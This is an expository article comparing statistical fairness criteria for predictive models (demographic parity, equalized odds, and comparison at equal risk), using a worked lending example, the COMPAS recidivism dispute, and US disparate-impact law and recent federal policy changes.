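# Comparing groups at equal risk when judging whether a model is fair

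## Three ways to compare how a model treats two groups

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on whether predictive models, and the decisions people base on them, treat individuals and groups fairly. A model might estimate how likely a borrower is to default on a loan, or how likely a defendant awaiting trial is to commit a crime. A bank or a court then acts on the estimate. To check for unfairness between groups, researchers usually compute a statistic for each group and see whether the figures match, but they disagree about which statistic to use. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) lists eleven that others have proposed as conditions of fairness. A public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, was largely due to the two sides citing different statistics.

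Both sides could appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The principle settles little by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, because people disagree about which similarities matter. Two loan applicants are alike in that both applied. They may also be alike in that both would have repaid, or in that both looked equally likely to repay when the bank decided. Each similarity gives a different comparison, and the same model can look fair by one comparison and unfair by another.

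### Outcome, risk and score

The outcome is what the model tries to predict. It is "positive" when the predicted event happens, whether or not that event is good, so in a model of loan default the positive outcome is default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, warn that this often causes confusion. When the positive outcome is something good, such as doing well in a job, a false negative means a lost opportunity. When the positive outcome is default, the lost opportunity comes from a false positive. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is positive.

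Risk is the probability of a positive outcome for a person, given the information available when the decision is made. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write it as r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y is the outcome (1 if positive, 0 if not) and x is everything the decision-maker can see about the person. A model produces a risk score, which is an estimate of r(x). The estimate may be poor, and some tools report a number from 1 to 10 instead of a probability. The decision-maker then picks a threshold and takes one action for everyone whose score reaches it and another for everyone below it. A group's risk distribution is the share of its members at each level of risk. The average of this distribution always equals the group's base rate.

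A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. For example, if the score predicts loan default, 30% of the people with a score of 30% default in each group.

### A lender with one threshold

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Each score is a 10%, 30% or 60% chance of default, and the scores are calibrated within both groups. Suppose also that the lender has no other information that would distinguish people with the same score, so the score equals their risk. The lender refuses everyone with a score above 50% and lends to everyone else, regardless of group. The groups differ only in how many members have each score.

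| Risk of default | Decision | Group A: applicants | Group A: would default | Group B: applicants | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approve | 200 | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| 30% | Approve | 300 | 90 | 300 | 90 |
| 60% | Refuse | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 410 | 1,000 | 260 |

The base rates are therefore 41% in group A and 26% in group B. The lender refuses half of group A and a fifth of group B.

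Sorting each group by decision and outcome shows the errors. For someone the lender refuses, the outcome is what would have happened if they had received the loan. A real lender never learns this, which is a serious obstacle in practice, but in this example we assume it is known.

| | Group A: would default | Group A: would repay | Group B: would default | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
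| Refused | 300 (true positives) | 200 (false positives) | 120 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) |
| Approved | 110 (false negatives) | 390 (true negatives) | 140 (false negatives) | 660 (true negatives) |
| All | 410 | 590 | 260 | 740 |

The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the lender refuses, out of all applicants who would repay. It is 200 out of 590 in group A, or 33.9%, and 80 out of 740 in group B, or 10.8%. The false negative rate is the share of applicants who would default that get a loan: 110 out of 410 in group A, or 26.8%, and 140 out of 260 in group B, or 53.8%. Both differences disadvantage group A. Compared with group B, the lender refuses applicants who would repay about three times as often and lends to applicants who would default about half as often.

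Reading along the rows instead, we find that 60% of the people the lender refuses in each group would have defaulted (300 out of 500 in group A and 120 out of 200 in group B). Whether the false positive rates differ therefore depends on the denominator. The standard definition divides wrong positive predictions by everyone whose outcome was negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides them by all positive predictions, which makes the lender's rate 40% in both groups.

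The 60% rate is the same in both groups partly because everyone above the threshold in this example has the same risk. Among approved applicants, 22% default in group A and 17.5% in group B. The lender has still treated applicants at the same risk alike, but the rates differ because a larger share of group A's approved applicants have a 30% risk of default.

### The three comparisons

All of the comparisons ask how often the lender refuses people in each group. They differ in which people they set side by side.

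| Applicants compared | Refused in group A | Refused in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Those who would repay | 33.9% | 10.8% |
| Those who would default | 73.2% | 46.2% |
| Those at 10% risk | 0% | 0% |
| Those at 30% risk | 0% | 0% |
| Those at 60% risk | 100% | 100% |

An unconditional comparison is between the groups' overall decision rates, with nothing held equal. Demographic parity means these rates are equal, and the lender misses it by 30 percentage points. A comparison at equal outcome is between people whose outcomes were the same, so it compares the groups separately among repayers and among defaulters. Error-rate parity, or equalized odds, means the groups' decision rates are equal in both sets, and the lender misses that too. A comparison at equal risk is between people who had the same risk when the lender decided, and it shows no gap between the groups at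 any risk level.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the lender wants to refuse 35% of each group. In group A, it refuses 350 of the 500 applicants at the 60% level, chosen at random. In group B, it refuses all 200 applicants at that level and 150 of the 300 at the 30% level, again chosen at random. Demographic parity now holds exactly, but an applicant with a 30% risk has a 50% chance of being refused in group B and no chance of being refused in group A.

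### Risk and what happened later

Equal outcome and equal risk are different but easy to confuse, because both seem to pick out people with the same claim to a loan. Hedden uses coins to show the difference. Everyone in a population receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and no prediction of the tosses can be better than one based on the labels. A coin labeled 0.6 had a 60% chance of heads before the toss, so landing tails does not show that the label was wrong.

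The lender's applicants at the 60% level are in the same position. Three in five would default, and nothing the lender can see distinguishes them from the two in five who would repay. All 200 false positives in group A come from this level. The lender correctly estimated their risk at 60%, but they were among those who would have repaid. An evaluator who sorts people by outcome uses information that nobody had at the time of the decision, and groups together people with very different risks. The 60% level accounts for 200 of group A's 590 repayers but only 80 of group B's 740.

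Risk is also difficult to use because it depends on what the decision-maker knows. If the lender knew only each applicant's group, everyone in group A would have a risk of 41% and everyone in group B a risk of 26%, and it would refuse nobody. If the lender had perfect foresight, the same applicants would each have a risk of either 0% or 100%. It would then refuse 410 people in group A and 260 in group B and make no errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel state the general rule that the average of a group's risk distribution stays at the base rate, while its shape depends on how well the available facts predict the outcome.

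This makes some statisticians wary of speaking of a person's own risk. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what "the risk" is that a man called Sam will die within a year. We can compute how often people like Sam die, but the answer depends on which attributes define "like Sam", which is known as the reference class problem. Nor can we check the figure against what happens to Sam, since he will either die or not. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that we can use data to refute a model's average prediction for a large class of people, but not to measure the probability for one member of it. "Equal risk" therefore means equal risk given particular information, and two evaluators with different information may disagree about who is at equal risk.

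### What to hold equal

The three comparisons share one form, which Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, call conditional parity. Among people with the same value of some variable Z, the decision must be independent of group. With D for the decision and G for the group, this means that for every value z,

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Z = z) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Z = z).

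If Z is empty, this is demographic parity. If Z is the outcome, it is equalized odds, and if Z is the risk, it is the comparison at equal risk. Z can also be a list of characteristics, such as income and credit history. The choice of Z determines which differences between people may justify different decisions. Ritov and colleagues explain this with a woman at a consulting firm who complains of sex discrimination. If she compares her treatment with that of men in her position, she implicitly allows the firm to treat people in other positions differently.

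Calibration is a different kind of condition, although it looks similar when written formally. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, write the common criteria as statements of independence. Demographic parity and equalized odds concern the prediction or decision, while calibration requires the outcome being predicted to be independent of group among people with the same score. Calibration therefore constrains only the score, so a lender could take a perfectly calibrated score and apply a stricter threshold to one group.

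The choice of Z can reverse a finding. In autumn 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Ritov and colleagues recount that when researchers compared men and women within each department, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments that admitted few people. Equal overall rates can also conceal departments that favour men and others that favour women, so neither overall parity nor parity within departments implies the other.

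Holding more variables equal does not necessarily make a better test. American insurers have long charged drivers more in mainly minority neighbourhoods, citing a higher risk of accidents. An evaluator who compares only drivers who share a postcode can hardly detect unfair treatment in a segregated city, because postcode stands in for race. Barocas and colleagues describe an employer who demands more schooling than a job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. Comparing equally educated applicants would not reveal the problem. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, therefore treat the choice of which variables to hold equal as a normative decision. They liken it to the step in European discrimination law at which a defendant must justify a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

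The same worry applies to the comparison at equal risk. Anyone who applies one threshold to one score will treat people with equal scores equally, however poorly the score measures risk. The lender's perfect record in the last three rows of the table is meaningful only because the example assumes that the score equals the risk.

Even with that stipulation, people can disagree about which comparison, if any, shows that the lender is unfair. A member of group A can point out that the lender refuses half of group A but only a fifth of group B, and that it refuses a third of the good payers in group A but only about a tenth of those in group B. The lender can answer that no one in group A would have fared better as a member of group B with the same risk. All of these statements are true, and no ordinary, imperfect model can make all the figures equal for both groups while their base rates differ.

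## The case for comparing overall rates

The lender refuses half of group A and a fifth of group B, and explains that group A's applicants are riskier. People who favour comparing overall rates can accept that this is true, but they want to know why those applicants are riskier and whether the reason should count against them.

### When risk reflects past injustice

American lending is a common example. Green, in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, lists redlining (lenders' refusal to serve minority neighbourhoods), discrimination by employers, limited access to ordinary credit, and bias in the criminal justice system as causes of racial gaps in income and wealth. People with less money miss more payments, which lowers their credit scores. The scores may still predict default quite well, but comparing only applicants with equal scores leaves out the effect of earlier discrimination on the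 scores themselves. Green reports that critics therefore call such a test self-defeating.

The moral objection is that the lender compounds an injustice. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in another textbook chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, a decision-maker does this by treating people worse because of a disadvantage caused by an earlier wrong. The objection doesn't depend on accuracy, and may even require the decision-maker to discount a factor that predicts well.

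In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) address people who worry only about measurement error. (Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity.) Suppose a credit score understates how reliable group A's members are. Most people would want to correct it, because the error reflects nothing that those members did or deserve. But members who went to bad schools did not deserve those either, so anyone who wants to remove the effect of the faulty score should also want to remove the effect of the bad schools. Hertweck and colleagues accept that individuals' circumstances partly reflect their own choices, but they find this explanation improbable for whole groups. They argue that if two groups start with equal potential and then choose differently on average, the cause must be something the members are not responsible for.

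The two cases still differ, because someone whose score is too low would repay, and so can also complain that they deserved the loan. Someone whose income is low because of a bad school may really default, and a lender who refuses them has not misjudged the risk. The argument for equal rates then depends on who should bear the burden of the earlier injustice.

It also depends on whether equal rates would harm the people they are meant to help. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) argues that an unjust cause does not justify demographic parity unless the intervention also avoids harming the disadvantaged group. To approve 80% of group A, as it does of group B, our lender would have to make 300 more loans to people with a 60% risk of default. About 180 of them would default, which would damage their credit scores and their chances of borrowing later.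 Green answers that reformers usually have in mind applicants near the threshold, who are generally unlikely to default, and that lenders can narrow a gap without closing it.

### What the comparison needs and what it shows

An evaluator can compare overall rates knowing only each applicant's group and the decision. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity. Equalized odds requires a reliable record of outcomes, which often does not exist. A lender does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can guess, which introduces error, or study only the people it approved, who are a biased sample. Green adds that these problems are worse if lenders refused one group more often in the past. Comparing people at equal risk has the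 same difficulty, because somebody has to estimate the risk, usually from the same records.

In automated hiring, overall rates may be almost all there is to compare. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its tool predicts job performance. One tool that rates video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If a score doesn't predict job performance, a group's lower scores don't justify hiring fewer of its members. The gap in overall rates is then informative even though nobody can measure errors or risk. But Narayanan's main point is that a worthless tool can also pass an audit for bias, and that vendors have used such audits to reassure their clients.

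Overall rates also show who receives the loans or jobs. Barocas and colleagues loosely connect demographic parity with a broad view of equal opportunity, which holds that society should give people of similar ability and ambition similar chances of success. Individuals differ in ability and ambition, but a defender of parity can argue that these differences average out across large groups. If so, a gap between groups in who gets good jobs is a sign that opportunities were unequal earlier. The connection is loose because equal rates today do not always lead to equality later, and because the same decision can be worth different amounts to different groups. For example, advertising may tell rich people about things they can afford but steer poor people toward payday loans.

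### Two worldviews

Computer scientists have tried to state what people must believe about the data in order to prefer one comparison to another. Friedler and colleagues introduced a framework for this, which Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, develop. It separates the construct, which is the attribute that really matters to the decision, from what the data record. For bail, the construct might be whether a defendant commits a crime, while the data record whether the police make an arrest. Since the construct is usually impossible to observe, evaluators have to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews:

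- "What you see is what you get": the data match the construct, so differences between groups in the data are real.
- "We're all equal": the construct has the same distribution in every group, so differences in the data come from bias.

Yeom and Tschantz match each worldview to a test by asking when a model amplifies a disparity, which happens when the gap in its decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. If we're all equal, the construct has no gap, so only demographic parity avoids amplification, and a perfectly accurate model would satisfy it. If the data are accurate, a model that satisfies equalized odds cannot amplify a disparity, and a perfect model would pass this test too. But if the data are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify a disparity.

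Binns, another researcher, instead pairs accurate data with calibration, reasoning that no applicant would then get a worse decision than someone less qualified. Yeom and Tschantz object that applying a threshold to calibrated scores can enlarge a gap between groups by any amount. Our lender doubles the gap even if its data are perfectly accurate. Group A's default rate is 15 percentage points higher than group B's, but its refusal rate is 30 points higher, because the lender refuses everyone at the 60% risk level, including the two in five who would repay, and group A has many more people at that level. This alone does not make the lender unfair, since Yeom and Tschantz regard avoiding amplification as neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

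The framework handles bias in measurement more easily than bias in society. If past discrimination has made group A's members more likely to default, then "we're all equal" is false when the construct is default. Someone who still wants demographic parity has to choose a different construct, such as how likely people would have been to repay if they had had equal opportunities. Hertweck and colleagues do something similar when they assume that groups have equal potential, whatever their present circumstances. Disputes about the worldviews are therefore partly about facts and partly about which attribute should matter.

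Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, and they define intermediate ones according to how biased the data are. If biased records accounted for 5 points of the 15-point gap between the lender's groups, the real gap would be 10 points, and a gap in refusals of more than 10 points would count as amplification.

### Objections and replies

A perfect predictor fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ. With perfect foresight, our lender would refuse 410 people in group A and 260 in group B. To equalize the refusal rates at 41%, it would have to refuse 150 people in group B who would repay. To equalize them at 26%, it would have to lend to 150 people in group A who would default. Either way, it gets 15% of one group wrong, or 7.5% on average across the two groups. Yeom and Tschantz prove that no model with demographic parity can do better. The average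 accuracy of such a model is at most 1 − d/2, where d is the difference between the base rates. When d is large, the model may become useless, as when it predicts physical strength but must give equal results for men and women.

Defenders can reply that the theorem measures accuracy against an outcome that may itself be biased or the product of injustice. This reply is good where the records are wrong, but weaker where the outcome is real and somebody has to bear the loss, as when a borrower does not repay a loan. Defenders can also ask for a smaller gap instead of exact equality, which reduces accuracy less.

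An overall gap can also disappear or reverse within subgroups. Berkeley's graduate division admitted 44% of men and 35% of women in 1973, although comparisons within departments slightly favoured women. To see how this can happen, imagine a university with two departments that treat men and women exactly alike:

| Department | Admission rate | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Women: applied | Women: admitted |
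|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective | 60% | 600 | 360 | 375 | 225 |
| More selective | 20% | 400 | 80 | 625 | 125 |
| Both | | 1,000 | 440 | 1,000 | 350 |

These invented figures match Berkeley's overall rates, although neither department treats men and women differently. Even if both departments admitted women at rates two percentage points higher than men's, 37% of women would get in overall, compared with 44% of men.

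The departmental figures are strong evidence against the charge that admissions committees favoured men, but they do not show why women applied where they did, or why those departments had so few places for their applicants. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* gives the example of teachers who encourage boys to study science more than equally talented girls. Comparing applicants within departments would leave out that influence. The overall gap would include it, but mixed with everything else that affects where people apply.

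A lender can refuse the same share of each group and still hold the groups to different standards. When the lender in the previous section refused 35% of each group, it refused half of group B's applicants at 30% risk and none of group A's. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) calls this kind of result blatantly unfair to the individuals whom a model singles out for random treatment. It recommends building the harm from historical injustice into other measures of fairness instead. A bank could also discourage a random half of one group from applying. Its approval rates would not change, so it would still satisfy demographic parity. Barocas and colleagues note that equalized odds and calibration would not detect this either.

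Many researchers respond by using overall rates only as a diagnostic. Narayanan says that fairness metrics can alert us to discrimination but that we shouldn't treat them as constraints to satisfy. Yeom and Tschantz likewise see a failed test as a reason to investigate. This position is more modest than claiming that fair decisions produce equal rates. The objections above are much weaker against it, because it requires an explanation for unequal rates but accepts that some explanations are good.

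### Who is responsible for an unjust gap

A disparity can be unjust even if the decision-maker did not cause it. Our lender did not create group A's higher default rate, and it applies the same threshold to everyone. If the higher rate comes from redlining by other banks decades ago, the gap in refusals may be evidence of a serious injustice but not of unequal treatment by this lender. Critics of overall rates often accept that the injustice exists. According to Green, their position is that correcting inequities in society is not the job of a credit model.

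Whether a lender must help close a gap it did not cause depends on one's view of equal opportunity. Barocas and colleagues distinguish three views, which differ on who should make up for past disadvantage. On the narrow view, nobody has to, because decision-makers need only treat people alike if they are alike now. On the broad view, the government should use taxes to equalize opportunities throughout people's lives. On the middle view, decision-makers should themselves discount differences that come from past injustice, especially at important moments such as university admission. For instance, a university might pay for summer classes for students from poor schools and might wait years to see the benefit.

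The middle view is more plausible for some decisions than for others. An employer can train a promising applicant who lacks a qualification. But applied strictly, the view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. Barocas and colleagues also cite the economist John Roemer, who asks "when the competition starts", meaning the point in life from which people are responsible for how they compare with others. Someone who thinks fair competition begins only at the first job will discount many more differences than someone who thinks it begins at birth.

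### Overall gaps in American law

American law gives overall rates a limited role. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a policy that does not mention race or sex can still be illegal if it disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court established the doctrine for employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

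The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. An evaluator divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's, and a result below 80% is a warning sign. Our lender approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, so its ratio is 62.5%. Berkeley's ratio is just under 80%. Lenders call this ratio the adverse impact ratio, and Green says many use 80% or 90% as a warning level.

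A low ratio does not establish liability. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that under Title VII, the plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer who proves this about a typing test may select applicants by how well they type, even if the groups' overall rates differ. The legal comparison thus starts with no characteristics held equal, and the employer must justify each one it wants to hold equal.

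The law also limits what employers may do to avoid a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which Yeom and Tschantz discuss, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because performance differed by race.

### The federal retreat since 2025

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases lower priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The department argued that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them to take race into account. Under the opinion's alternative, a disparity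 matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Manatt's *DOJ: EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*.

The opinion would also make gaps much easier to justify. An employer would only need to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The department lists aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks among the practices employers could generally use. The department therefore objects both to the first step, comparing overall rates, and to how much an employer must then prove.

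Other agencies have moved away from disparate impact too. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

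The EEOC also plans to repeal the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the repeal had gone to the White House for review. Repeal would remove the standard method employers use to prove that a test is job-related, though courts might continue to apply the Guidelines' principles.

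Some of the changes would make overall rates harder to compare, because the comparison requires a record of people's groups, though not of their outcomes. According to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026), the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966, which count employees by sex, race and job category. The agency also planned to drop the requirement that employers keep records for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

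These steps don't change Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and according to the National Law Review article, more states and cities are applying their own disparate-impact standards or requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

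## The case for comparing people with the same outcome

An overall refusal rate combines applicants who would have repaid with applicants who would have defaulted. Half of group A's applicants are refused a loan, but most of them would have defaulted, and the lender was wrong only about those who would have repaid. Comparing people with the same outcome means looking at these two kinds of applicant separately. The 2016 dispute over COMPAS centered on this kind of comparison.

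### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS was sold by a company called Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

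| COMPAS label | Black: did not reoffend | Black: reoffended | White: did not reoffend | White: reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |
| Low | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |
| All | 1,795 | 1,901 | 1,488 | 966 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

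Northpointe replied that this was the wrong measure, because Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. The table above roughly supports this. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar argument after reanalysing 5,278 of ProPublica's cases, though they said they were not advocating for COMPAS. They found these reoffending rates:

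| COMPAS label | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Once they knew a defendant's score, adding race did not significantly improve their predictions. They concluded that Black defendants had higher average scores because they were more likely to be arrested again, not because the test was biased.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, although COMPAS is meant to give probabilities for three categories. But the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap. With ProPublica's grouping, the false positive rates they calculated were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the rates fell to 14% and 5%. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio rises from about two to almost three.

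According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in building its two-year dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The mistake affects the share of high scorers who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The two sides therefore agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which defendants to compare. Both patterns can occur together when base rates differ, as they did here (51% and 39%).

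### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

The usual definitions of equality at equal outcome come from Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, published in the same year. Equalized odds is conditional parity with the outcome, Y, held equal (D is again the decision and G the group):

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

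The condition for y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. The condition for y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and therefore the false negative rates.

Equal opportunity is weaker. It applies only to people whose outcome is the one that should earn them the benefit, such as those who would repay a loan, and requires nothing for those who would default. Hardt and colleagues write this favourable outcome as Y = 1. In our lending example Y = 1 means default, so the condition becomes

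Pr(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 0).

Our lender fails this test because it refuses 33.9% of group A's good payers and 10.8% of group B's. ProPublica found the same kind of failure among defendants who did not reoffend.

Unlike demographic parity, both conditions always allow a perfect predictor. They are also easy to check if outcomes are known, because an evaluator needs only each person's group, decision and outcome. The evaluator doesn't have to see how the model works, which helps when the model is a trade secret. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a drawback: models can work in quite different ways, some of which seem fairer than others, and still produce identical statistics, so an evaluator with only these three facts can't tell them apart.

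### The claims of people who would have repaid

ProPublica answered Northpointe by asking whose perspective matters. Judges, who use the scores, may be satisfied if a high score means the same thing for everyone, but a defendant who was wrongly classified as a future criminal sees it differently.

The moral argument starts from the purpose of pretrial detention, which here is to prevent crime. Detaining a defendant who would not commit a crime prevents nothing, so that person loses their freedom by mistake. Courts can't avoid all such mistakes, but a Black defendant who would not reoffend has the same claim to release as a white defendant who would not, so neither should be twice as likely as the other to be wrongly detained. The same goes for loan applicants who would repay.

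Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a general principle behind this. They propose that people who are equal in the feature that justifies unequal treatment should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. The principle leaves open what that feature is. They show that if it is the true outcome, and the benefit or harm is the decision, the principle becomes equalized odds. Other choices lead to other criteria.

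The argument therefore depends on whether the outcome justifies the decision, which can be disputed. Police may stop a drunk driver who would have got home without hitting anyone, and few people would say the driver had the same claim to be left alone as a sober one. If risk justifies a stop, perhaps it also justifies refusing a loan. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and complains that the literature has mostly assumed, without examination, that they matter.

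The argument also supports equal opportunity better than it supports equalized odds. Someone who would have repaid can complain about being refused. It is less clear who can complain that the lender mistakenly approves 53.8% of group B's defaulters but only 26.8% of group A's. Group A's defaulters might object that they were approved less often, but they had no claim to a loan.

### Hellman on the balance of errors

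Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different reason to look at errors. Knowing whether a score means the same thing in both groups helps us decide what to believe about a person with that score. But fairness is usually about how we treat people, and to judge that we also need to know how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other.

How much weight to give each kind of error depends on the decision. At an airport, a needless search does little harm and a missed terrorist could kill many people, so it makes sense to accept many false positives. For criminal trials, the jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. We could state either policy as a required level of confidence ("convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt") or as a ratio of errors ("ten wrongful acquittals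 for each wrongful conviction"). If courts required less confidence to convict Black defendants, everyone would recognise this as racial discrimination. Hellman argues that applying a different error ratio to them would also be discrimination.

This suggests comparing each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. Hellman calls equality of these ratios error ratio parity. In ProPublica's data the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.9% to 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% to 47.7%). COMPAS's errors look as if freeing a dangerous person counted as the worse mistake when the defendant was Black, and detaining a harmless one when the defendant was white.

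Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. Blackstone's ratio is meant for people with similar evidence against them. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, we would expect courts to free far more than ten for each one they convicted. A group's error rates cover everyone in it, whether the evidence against them is strong or weak, so those rates also depend on the group's risk distribution. Our lender applies the same 50% threshold to both groups, but its ratio is 1.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

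So a difference in the ratio is a reason to investigate. Hellman thinks the difference matters most when one of the groups has suffered discrimination, because two troubling explanations are then likely. The records may be biased, as when arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Or the records may be accurate but using them may compound an earlier injustice, as when a parole board counts a prisoner's childhood abuse against them because abuse victims are more likely to reoffend.

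After this concession, it is not obvious what the error ratio adds. Differing base rates would already give an evaluator reason to ask about biased records and past injustice. Hellman's answer is that the errors show what those differences do to people, which raises the stakes and can justify spending more on better data. An example about exams makes this vivid:

| Grade | Women: prepared | Women: unprepared | Men: prepared | Men: unprepared |
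|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 22 | 57 |

An A means about the same for both sexes, since 75% of the women and 76% of the men who get one are prepared. But 22 of the 38 prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 prepared women. A school that saw these results would presumably want to know why, though Hellman doesn't claim that they prove the exam unfair.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq suggests judging a crime-prediction tool by its effect on a minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime, who are often of the same race as the offender. Hellman disagrees, arguing that benefits to some members of a group do not make up for errors about others. If the exam misjudges well-prepared men, less-prepared men who never took it may face weaker competition for jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

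### Acting without knowing the outcome

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made. A judge can't follow the instruction "treat defendants who won't reoffend alike", because the judge doesn't know who they are. In a related objection, Flores and colleagues suspected that ProPublica had mixed up cause and effect, because one of its statistical models used defendants' later reoffending to predict their earlier scores. This seems too harsh, since researchers can use a model to describe who got high scores without claiming that later conduct caused those scores. But a judge still can't use the comparison to decide individual cases.

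Defenders can reply that equalized odds is a standard for procedures. Jurors don't know which defendants are innocent either, but we can still ask how often trials convict innocent people, and change the rules of evidence if it happens too often. Hellman cites the philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who argue that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. A court could aim for this without knowing whether any particular defendant is innocent.

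Hardt and colleagues also show how to satisfy the standard in practice. The decision-maker first uses past cases to estimate how scores relate to outcomes in each group. It then chooses a separate threshold for each group, or picks randomly between two thresholds, so that the expected error rates match. For a new applicant, it needs only the score and the group.

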